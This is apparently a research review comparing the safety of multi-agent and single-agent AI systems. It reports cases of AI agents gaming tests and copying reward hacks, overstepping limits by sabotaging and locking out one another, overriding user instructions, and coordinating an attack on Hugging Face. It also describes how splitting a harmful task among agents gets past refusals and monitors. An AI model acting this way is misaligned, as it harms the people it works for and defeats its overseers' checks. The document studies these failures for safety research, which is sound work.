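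*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* makes almost the opposite prediction, that users will abandon uncooperative systems, regulators will reject them, and more cooperative rivals will outcompete them. As with safety certificates, which prediction is right probably depends on whether the harm falls on the agent's user or on strangers, and on whether anyone can see it.

Bariach and Law want as much investment in the rules and incentives of the agents' shared environment as in aligning individual models. They don't conclude that people should have only a few agents, but their argument does count against promoting agents before those rules exist, since every new fleet of agents would enter an environment that nobody governs.

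Defenders of distributed AI can reply that monolithic agents compete too. A company with one scrupulous general agent can lose customers to a company with a ruthless one, just as the boats lose their catch. Only enforcement or a single dominant system would remove this pressure. The fishing-fleet argument therefore supports enforcing rules on competing agents more strongly than it supports making AI monolithic.

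### Testing, inspection and withdrawal

Tomašev and colleagues accept that developers could test a single AGI before release, whereas a patchwork might arrive unnoticed. A single model from a known developer is also easier to deal with after release, because inspectors can examine the model and its training, and the developer can switch it off if something goes wrong. In a market of agents from many companies, there may be nobody with the authority to inspect them all or shut them down.

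Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, concludes from this that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, accepts their use if a human follows what they are doing, which he thinks is possible with perhaps fewer than ten. OpenAI had recently used about 10,000 agents on one problem.

His worry has some force. Ten agents form 45 pairs that could exchange messages, while 10,000 form almost 50 million. An orchestrator can reduce this to one connection per sub-agent, but a person still can't read 10,000 streams of work. However, a limit on the number of agents might lead developers to give the same work to fewer, more capable agents. If nine agents did the work of 10,000, a supervisor would have fewer messages to follow, but more of the reasoning would take place inside the models, where nobody can read it.

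Others would limit the number of developers instead of the number of agents. Alexander's fallback plan, in which the most careful companies get ahead and stop together, would leave a few companies in control of the most powerful systems for a time. *Multinational AGI Consortium*, a 2023 proposal by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, would go much further by allowing only one international body to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. Inspectors would then know where to look, but the consortium would hold the kind of exclusive power that Naam and Forethought fear.

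The legal version of the argument concerns what lawyers call the problem of many hands. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act, which assigns duties to companies according to their role, fits agents poorly because several parties shape what an agent does. When agents from different companies interact, a regulator needs information about the whole network that no single company can collect. The paper suggests that the EU's AI Office or another central body should pool the information companies already have to provide.

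But a single agent can also involve several parties. Suppose a travel agent built on one model books a flight through an outside payment tool and pays twice. The model's developer, the company that offers the assistant, the maker of the tool and the user may all have contributed to the error. *Regulating AI Agents* observes that tool makers often fall outside the AI Act's main categories. Hammond and colleagues add that if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, perhaps nobody is liable, even with one agent. Where several parties are clearly responsible, joint and several liability already lets the victim claim the full amount from any one of them.

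The power to inspect and withdraw an AI system also depends more on ownership than on architecture. A company can switch off a thousand of its own agents, but a developer that has published a single model's weights can't recall the copies. Even with the only copy of a monolithic model, an inspector still can't read its plans from its internal numbers, which is why Drexler wanted separate parts.

*TRUST* (2026), which proposes a decentralised system for checking AI, objects that central providers write their own safety standards and settle disputes about their own products. It also points out that an outage at a large provider can make thousands of applications fail at once. These are serious objections to trusting a few companies without outside inspectors, but not to a system whose inspectors have real powers. Many networks would also be vulnerable to outages, since they run on the same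 providers' models. *TRUST* also concedes that when a swarm fails, the visible error is often far from its cause, which is an important point in its opponents' favour.

### How shared scaffolding evolves

Language agents raise a further problem because much of their scaffolding is public. Training a frontier model takes enormous resources, but almost anyone can copy an agent's scaffolding, rewrite its prompts and share the result. Within days, other developers can copy the best versions and change them again. This works like natural selection, with developers deciding which versions survive.

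Developers may prefer versions that earn money or work without supervision, even if they are unsafe. Selection can also favour traits that nobody wanted. Suppose one scaffold finishes 80% of its tasks and reports finishing 80%, while another finishes 70% and reports 90%. If developers choose based on these reports, they will copy the one that exaggerates. This can happen even if no one designs the agent to deceive and the agent doesn't understand that it is exaggerating.

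Readable parts might even make dangerous changes easier. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini want an agent's goals in text files so that people can check and correct them. An agent with permission to edit those files could change its own goals or give itself a larger memory. Finding and altering a goal among a model's billions of internal numbers would be much harder. A developer can prevent such edits by denying the agent access to its own files, but every developer who copies the scaffold would have to keep that restriction.

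The comparison with monolithic AI is less one-sided than this suggests. Hammond and colleagues consider training the most obvious selection pressure on today's leading models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers towards whatever scores well, and people can't easily inspect the result. A programmer can compare two versions of a scaffold line by line, but few people have reason to inspect thousands of versions, and a change that looks harmless may matter only in combination with others.

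Open copying can also spread good designs. If a popular scaffold logs all messages and asks for approval before large payments, new versions inherit both features unless someone removes them. People will be tempted to remove the approval step because it slows the agent down, but they have less reason to remove the log, which uses few resources. Advocates who work on scaffolding should therefore expect safeguards to survive copying better when they take little time or computing power.

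### Preparing without promoting

Davenport wants to prevent large groups of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead advises organisations on how to govern them. It argues that since anyone can now deploy agents, an organisation should ask whether it can manage them and whether the reward justifies the risk. Because some failures can't be attributed to any one agent, it recommends governing the whole system as well as its members. An organisation that can't do this would have reason to wait before deploying agents.

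Hammond and colleagues take a similar position. They say they expect people to build advanced agents but don't necessarily want this to happen. They recommend testing agents together before release, giving agents identifiers, recording which systems depend on one another and finding ways to undo an agent's actions.

Some of these preparations would also make agent networks more attractive. Identifiers help strangers' agents trust one another, and common standards risk letting networks outgrow their safeguards, a danger Tomašev and colleagues warned of. An advocate who wants to prepare for networks without speeding their growth therefore has to be selective. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to pay for communication standards, which make agents more useful and bring in revenue, but to spend too little on tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents. An advocate could fund those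 tools without giving companies much more reason to connect their agents.

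## Whether safe agents make a safe system

Monitoring tools and incident reports catch failures after companies have connected their agents. Developers would rather know beforehand that a network will be safe, and the easiest way to find out would be to test each agent alone. That only works if the network has compositional safety, meaning that the system is safe whenever each of its parts is safe. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that current safety testing assumes this property, because testers examine individual models and companies then combine them.

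Some arguments for distributed AI try not to depend on compositional safety. Drexler, for example, relied on critics and human decisions to contain unreliable components. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is mostly about a single language agent, so anyone who uses it to promote networks of such agents also needs compositional safety.

Whether safe agents make a safe system can depend on the safety property. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) points out that a group may be hard to correct or monitor even if each member is easy to correct and monitor. The group may also have dangerous abilities that no member has.

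### Two adverts and one manager

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give a small example of two agents that each behave acceptably alone but not together. A company is considering two adverts, each controlled by a different AI agent. An agent can launch its advert without permission, ask the manager, or scrap the advert. If both adverts run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%.

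Each agent expects its own advert to gain 0.48 units if it runs alone and the other advert to lose 0.48. Both are quite unsure, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true values but sometimes chooses the worse option, especially when the options are close.

If agent 2 scraps its advert, agent 1 expects 0.48 from launching its own and 0.49 from asking the manager, because the manager would probably stop a bad advert. Agent 1 therefore asks. Agent 2 also asks if agent 1 scraps its advert. Both agents are corrigible, meaning they let people oversee and stop them.

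The table gives their expectations when neither has scrapped its advert, with agent 1's first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents ask, agent 1 expects 0.39. It expects 0.41 if it launches instead, which stops the manager from running only the other advert. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking, so it launches too. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice, and it is the only one in which the agents don't choose at random. Both agents expect less than if they had both asked, and the manager has no say over either advert.

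Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible if it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to ask and if, in every such equilibrium, each agent finds asking at least as good as its other options. Their proof starts with a lone agent whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution. The agent asks as long as the value it expects is within σ²/2β of zero, where σ is the standard deviation and β measures how error-prone the manager is. The manager's veto is more useful when the agent is more uncertain and when the manager makes fewer errors. If σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.48 only just asks.

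When the other agent has already launched, the relevant value is the difference a second advert would make. If the adverts' values simply added up, this difference would be the value of the second advert alone, and corrigible agents would make a corrigible group, however many there were. With a shared budget, agent 1's advert makes a difference of 0.4 times the gap between the two adverts' values. Agent 1 expects this to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. The variance is only 0.32, which lowers the limit to 0.16, so agent 1 would rather launch than ask.

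The proof refutes compositional safety as a general rule, but it doesn't show how often real agents would fail this way. The agents in the example were already close to the limit, and they could not talk to each other. The failure also depends on the manager being fallible, since asking would never be worse than launching if the manager always chose the best option. Agrawal and colleagues report that the same failure appears with many other ways of combining the agents' values. They suggest designing systems so that the combined value is roughly the sum of the agents' values. In this example, giving each advert its own budget might be enough to achieve that.

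### When no agent sees the whole task

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measures how the division of work affects safety by giving harmful requests to a lone agent and to groups of specialists. The specialists were copies of the lone agent's model with different tools. The agents worked in a web browser, in a coding environment or on a desktop computer. In the browser, for example, one specialist might click while another filled in forms. The groups' layouts included a star, in which an orchestrator instructs the other agents, a chain, in which each agent passes its output to the next, and a mesh, in which agents communicate directly with none in charge.

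The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed in each layout.

| Layout | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator with one executor | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator that directs one executor step by step | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| Star with two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Star with four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
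| Chain of four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

In the browser, the lone agent refused 75% of the harmful requests at the planning stage, while the star with two specialists refused 40%. The specialists then received small instructions that looked harmless. In the coding chain, agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program in turn, so a harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. Xian and colleagues liked fixed procedures because people can trace an error through them, but this one had the worst rate in the table. The desktop figures are less certain because the rise from 4.5% to 15.9% represents an increase from two tasks to seven.

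An orchestrator with a single executor was safer than the lone agent in the browser and on the desktop, and the mesh was slightly safer in the browser. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the mesh did well there because every agent could see the full goal and refuse it. But no group layout was safer than the lone agent in all three environments.

The model made at least as much difference as the layout. GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any layout, and Claude Sonnet 4 no more than 7%. GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful coding tasks. Splitting the work between two specialists raised the share of harmful browser tasks completed from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B. On the desktop, however, even strong models became more vulnerable under simple delegation.

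These results are encouraging for groups of well-aligned models, but less so for the networks many advocates expect. The economic case for specialised agents relies on cheaper models, and Xian and colleagues would deliberately use weaker ones. If those models have also had weaker safety training, dividing the work could remove much of the protection they have. Anderson describes how a hacking group has already exploited this kind of division by having Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking parts and pass them to other Claude agents.

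### Organisations that forget their scruples

Legitimate businesses can face a similar problem when profit conflicts with ethics. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared lone agents with AI consultancies and software teams on 12 tasks with such a conflict. They scored each result for business value and ethics. In the consulting tasks, the ethics score measured how closely the proposal followed the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude on.

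In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from loans, and its data showed that poorer customers and some minorities paid the most in fees and refinancing. A single agent refused to target them and proposed a fairer lending business. An AI organisation recommended finding customers in low-income postcodes and keeping documents to defend the practice. The single agent scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business value, while the organisation scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

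Across the consulting tasks, the groups running Claude Opus 4.1 were clearly less ethical than lone agents. Lone agents' more frequent refusals explained only about 22% of the gap. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from groups gave the groups' proposals an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for proposals from lone agents.

The transcripts suggest why. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those responsible for web searches or financial projections just did their assigned tasks. When an agent objected by email, the others sometimes ignored the objection and stopped writing to that agent. In the software team, one agent devised a strategy that promoted misinformation and asked a colleague to review it. The colleague approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organisations with different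 structures and found that the gap did not depend strongly on structure.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings. The table gives the organisations' average score minus the lone agents', on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
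| Deciding which patients to treat for sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| Recommending news | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

GPT models showed no consistent gap between working alone and working in groups. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both settings, and GPT-5-mini groups often failed at basic coordination, such as formatting emails.

Where Opus 4.5 closed the ethics gap between groups and single agents, it also removed most of the groups' business advantage. The tasks make some conflict between business and ethics almost unavoidable. For example, a system that gets more views by recommending false news will score better on business and worse on ethics, whether it has one agent or eight. The groups may therefore have been less ethical partly because they pursued the business goal more effectively.

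Shen and colleagues also ran versions in which they prompted agents to ignore ethics, which gives some idea of how lone agents behave under more pressure. In the news task, lone agents in these versions scored about the same as groups on both measures. In the sepsis task, they still consistently refused to discharge patients when doing so would threaten their lives, while groups were more willing to save money. The trade-off can explain the news result, but working in a group seems to have weakened the agents' restraint in the sepsis task.

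### The order in which agents speak

Agents that follow the same rules can reach different decisions when they speak in a different order. Bajaj and colleagues had four agents, acting as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, assess 5,760 invented credit applications. Each agent could read what the earlier ones had written, and the last one made the decision. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders while keeping the prompts and applications the same.

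They report that the approval rate varied by 59 percentage points with small models and by at least 21 points with large ones. Elsewhere in the paper, they give narrower ranges, with approval rates from 67% to above 95% for small models and a 14-point difference for large ones. Even a 14-point difference would matter to applicants. Approval was lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did.

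Wording also affected decisions. When an early agent called a risk "slightly elevated but acceptable", later risk managers tended to treat the phrase as a warning, and denials were 23% higher than with neutral descriptions of the same data. People could read every message, but reading them one at a time would not reveal that the order of the agents had changed the outcome.

Groups of large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time, and later agents corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Groups of small models agreed about 90% of the time, and later agents corrected about 20% of errors. If capable agents nearly always repeat the first one's view, a company that uses four of them gets little more than one independent opinion.

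Having the agents vote separately, with a fifth agent judging the votes, removed the effect of order. However, the version built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from applicants with poor credit. This nearly eliminated differences between demographic groups, but the system no longer distinguished good credit risks from bad ones. The 70-billion-parameter version approved 75% of applicants with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit.

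Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how agents interact and not on the size or alignment of the model. But their own results suggest that the model matters too. The larger model avoided the smaller one's failure in the voting experiments, and models differed greatly in the harmful-request experiments. Their results do support testing a group of agents in the exact order in which they will work, and testing it again if that order changes.

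### How cheating spreads

A lone agent's cheating affects its own work, but in a group other agents may copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, where each working session counts as one agent. About four fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one wrong test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions told them not to write code just to pass a test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task honestly.

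When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating code labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The rise from 7% to 94% overstates the influence of teammates, because the team instructions also said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid told lone agents the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated. A better measure comes from an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

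| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and notes that, in another group's study, an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

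A lone agent with a memory could have much the same problem. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier work, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's. The record of an accepted cheat therefore seems to matter more than the number of agents, though a larger group is more likely to produce the first cheat. If each agent cheated independently 7% of the time, the chance of at least one cheat would be 25% in a group of four and 69% in a group of 16.

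In one experiment, catching cheats did not prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. These agents could learn from the cheats' code how to pass a test that honest work could not pass. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, one warning in the team chat reduced cheating to 20%, but when the cheat was labelled "accepted", 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after a second.

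Vaid also placed a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after agents first copied it, 30% were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Fresh starts also helped in other tests. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. This supports Drexler's advice to start each job from a copy with no memory.

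Peers may influence agents similarly outside experiments, since Anderson reports that OpenAI agents cited their peers' actions while attacking another company in July 2026.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

In Vaid's experiments, all the agents had the same job. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents sharing a codebase had conflicting instructions. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert a program from Python into a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

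All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They stopped one another's programs, disabled accounts and disguised their own software so the others would not remove it. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In other runs, the agents realised that their instructions conflicted, apologised, cleaned up and asked a person to decide.

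Newer models generally reached a truce more often. Mythos 5 did so in 98% of its runs, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. But a truce wasn't always what the users wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. This is less destructive than sabotage, but the agents still made a decision that belonged to people.

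The experiment did not include a single agent with all three instructions for comparison. Such an agent would probably notice the contradiction and ask which language to use. An orchestrator could do the same, because it would see all three instructions. In an open market, the instructions would come from different owners, and there might be no agent that sees them all. The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents with different owners than about modules inside one product. Agents can also cooperate too readily, as they did when they formed cartels in simulated markets.

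### Groups that improved on their members

The best evidence for distributed designs comes from systems where some agents are assigned to find faults. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) built a group of agents that write documents. One agent writes a draft, another checks its claims against the sources, and a critic judges the argument without seeing the sources. The software controls what each agent can read, so the critic can't look up a source even if another agent asks it to. A draft must satisfy both the checker and the critic before it can proceed.

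Over 474 writing tasks, the source checker classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. On average, the group's quality scores rose by 79% between the first draft and the accepted version, which took 4.3 rounds. In one case, Waites asked for a literature review that the available material could not support. At first the writer made things up, but after five rounds of criticism the group refused the task and proposed alternatives, though nobody had told the agents to do this.

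This is the kind of result Drexler hoped for, but it comes from observing a working system, without a controlled comparison. Waites did not give a single agent the sources and tell it to check its own draft, so the benefit may have come from the checking itself rather than from using separate agents. The 52% also depends on the checker's judgement, and all the agents used models from the same family.

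Adversarial checking has some experimental support. Waites cites a 2018 experiment in which Irving and colleagues asked a classifier to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating agents chose the pixels. The classifier judged the debate while seeing very little of each image, and people may be in a similar position when they oversee a much more capable AI system.

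Debate has also helped agents decide when to refuse. In *MADRA* (2025), several agents discussed whether household tasks were safe for a robot. Over the first two rounds of debate, they rejected more of the unsafe tasks and fewer of the safe ones. The drop in mistaken refusals matters because a robot that refused every task would be safe but useless. Adding a critic improved performance by about 5%.

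*MaMa* (2026) describes software that automatically searches for groups of agents that stay safe even if one member turns hostile. The best designs it found mostly added agents to review or approve actions. For example, one agent might request an action, a second propose exactly what to do, and a third approve it. These approvers were added to protect the system, whereas the reviewers in the AI software teams tended to run existing tests and approve the work. That difference may explain why adding reviewers helped in *MaMa* but did little in the software teams.

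Debate can also make a group of agents perform worse. In one case from *MADBench* (2026), a group updated a user's address, then sent a payment that it had wrongly come to treat as part of the request. A lone agent with the same context only updated the address. In another run, three of the five agents were working against the group. The two honest agents began with the right answer but became unsure after one round of debate.

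Anthropic found a related weakness in groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among them. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17–36%. Lone agents with all the facts were right almost every time. A group could likewise overlook a safety concern that only one agent holds.

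A group is therefore more likely to benefit from a checker that can block an action than from one that only gives an opinion. Waites's source checker could hold back a draft, while the ethical agents in the AI consultancies could only send emails. A checker with the power to refuse also needs to see the whole task. This complicates Drexler's advice to give each system only the information it needs, because the specialists that saw the least of the task were often the ones that carried out harmful requests. A design could still guard against collusion by limiting what most agents see, while giving one independent checker the full request and a veto.

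### A comparison at equal ability

None of these experiments settles whether distributed AI is safer in general, because most of them change several things at once. A group may use more computing power than a lone agent, do the job better, or include a critic. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends comparing groups with lone agents that have the same computing budget. It also argues that groups are easiest to justify when their members really differ, for example in models, permissions or owners.

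Hagag and colleagues come closest to comparing systems of equal ability because they also measured success on harmless tasks. In the browser, the lone GPT-4o agent and the orchestrator that directed one executor step by step both completed 92.9% of the harmless tasks, but the lone agent completed 10% of the harmful ones and the pair 3%. The star with two specialists completed 95.2% of the harmless tasks and 38% of the harmful ones. The pair lost its safety advantage in the coding environment, where it completed more of the harmful tasks than the lone agent (25% compared with 9.4%) and more of the harmless ones (70% compared with 58%).

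A better test would compare three systems that use the same model, tools and total computing power:

- a lone agent;
- a lone agent whose work a fresh copy of the same model checks, with the power to block it;
- a group that divides the work and has an equally powerful checker.

Researchers would adjust the tasks or budgets until all three systems did equally well on harmless work. They would then measure how often each system carried out harmful requests, broke its instructions, acted without required approval or refused harmless work. They should repeat the test with a different model as the checker, and with one faulty agent in the group. The lone agent with a checker matters most to this dispute, because if it were as safe as the group, developers could get the benefit of checking without dividing the rest of the work.

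The test would need many tasks, because the best current models already refuse most harmful requests. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 5% one takes about 430 tasks per system, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. The harmful-request experiments used between 44 and 160 tasks in each environment. A funder considering whether to promote distributed designs could pay for this comparison first. Until someone runs it, the evidence supports promoting independent checkers with a veto more than promoting groups of agents.

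## Whether risk spread over many agents is harder to see

A checker with a veto can stop only the faults it notices, and dividing the work among agents changes what it can notice. Supporters of distributed designs expect danger to show up in the messages between agents, which the operator can log and search. Opponents expect it to build up unseen in the connections of a large network, even if every agent passes inspection. Researchers use the term "systemic risk" for harm that arises from the connections among parts and that nobody can find by inspecting any one part.

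### Messages that nobody reads

Logging the agents' messages helps only if someone reads the logs. A large network would send far too many messages for people to read, so operators would have other AI models read most of them. The safety of the network would then depend on whether those models notice what the agents miss.

The messages may also become harder to understand if developers train agents as a team. Anderson expects limits on message length and the number of turns to make agents use shorthand, but nobody has yet shown how much shorthand they will use.

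Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring each agent separately fails when someone splits a harmful task among several agents. He knows of no system in use that monitors agents any other way. Tests before release also mostly examine agents one at a time. Apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent test Anderson found in developers' published safety reports was Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated vending-machine business.

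### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately began to coordinate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not stop the coordination in time, and it discovered its agents' role about a week after the breach. These numbers come from an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, summarised in Greenblatt (2026).

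Opponents of distributed AI can fairly point out that warning signs can fail to reach the right people even when one company owns all the agents and their records. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team noticed unauthorised communication in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. In an open market, the people who see the first signs might work for a different company from those with the power to act. OpenAI also found that agents had adopted goals from one another, which tests of each agent alone could easily miss.

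Supporters can reply that the records were very informative once people examined them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the investigators identified about 70,000 messages and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. Some agents had refused to take part and written that the attack was unethical. This would have been a useful warning if anyone had been reading, but OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning were not running on these tests. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but this estimate may be generous because the company has improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

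The incident gives neither side much evidence about how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. The agents ran under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely in the same kind of test. The setup also differed from the designs that Drexler and the DeepMind team recommend, because nobody had assigned the agents roles or given them independent critics.

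The incident is also a problem for supporters of monolithic AI. The agents were separate runs of general models, and any company that runs many copies of one general agent has the same setup. A developer can therefore end up with a multi-agent system without choosing to build one.

### What a shared blind spot does to three checkers

Anderson concludes that a monitor should always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. He is concerned about correlated failure, in which several components fail together from a shared cause.

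Suppose three checkers each examine all of a piece of work that contains 1,000 faults, and each misses 100 of them. If their misses are unrelated, only about one fault gets past all three.

Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's misses come from a shared cause, such as a false belief that all three models learned from the same web pages. All three miss those 20 faults. Their other misses are still unrelated, so these add only about half a fault on average. About 2% of faults now get past all three, 20 times as many as before, although each checker's accuracy is unchanged.

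| Number of checkers | Faults that all miss if misses are unrelated | Faults that all miss if a fifth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

After the second checker, almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, and adding more checkers of the same kind can't reduce it. A little similarity is enough to produce this effect. In the example, the correlation between any two checkers' misses is only about 0.18, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

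### How alike the errors of language models are

Real language models often resemble one another more closely than the checkers in the example. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. For 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

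Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, so better models may not solve the problem. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%, on the multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key.

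Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such similarity does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation of r, a formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

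k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This panel of nine models is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ 4.1). Adding more judges with the same correlation of 0.39 could never raise the total above about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.39). All nine models were wrong at the same time on 5.1% of the items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than 0.1%. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Some of the shared errors are open to dispute, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

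*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates that ten agents running the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their prediction market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone.

Comparing models two at a time can also hide how often the whole group fails. Suppose each of three checkers misses 100 faults in 1,000, and any two of them share ten misses. Ten faults get past all three if every pair shares the same ten, but none do if each pair shares a different ten. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations can't distinguish these cases. He also tested 67 models from 21 providers on maths problems. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% he estimated from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure is based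 on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Anderson's advice to take the monitor from a different family may help less than he hopes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple probes to read each model's judgement from its internal activity, and measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of probe it rose slightly. Correlation explained only about half of these joint errors. The rest came from the probes' individual error rates, since two inaccurate probes will often both be wrong by chance. An operator choosing a monitor should therefore consider its accuracy at least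 as much as who made it.

### Why extra checks can still be worth having

Shared errors limit the value of extra checks but don't remove it. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and accepted 48 of the agents' programs for testing. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, where independent failures would have produced about 115.

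Most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification, which every agent had received, so using more varied models would not remove that cause. Still, when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible trios had no failures. This is good evidence for using several agents, as long as nobody calculates the benefit by assuming that they fail independently.

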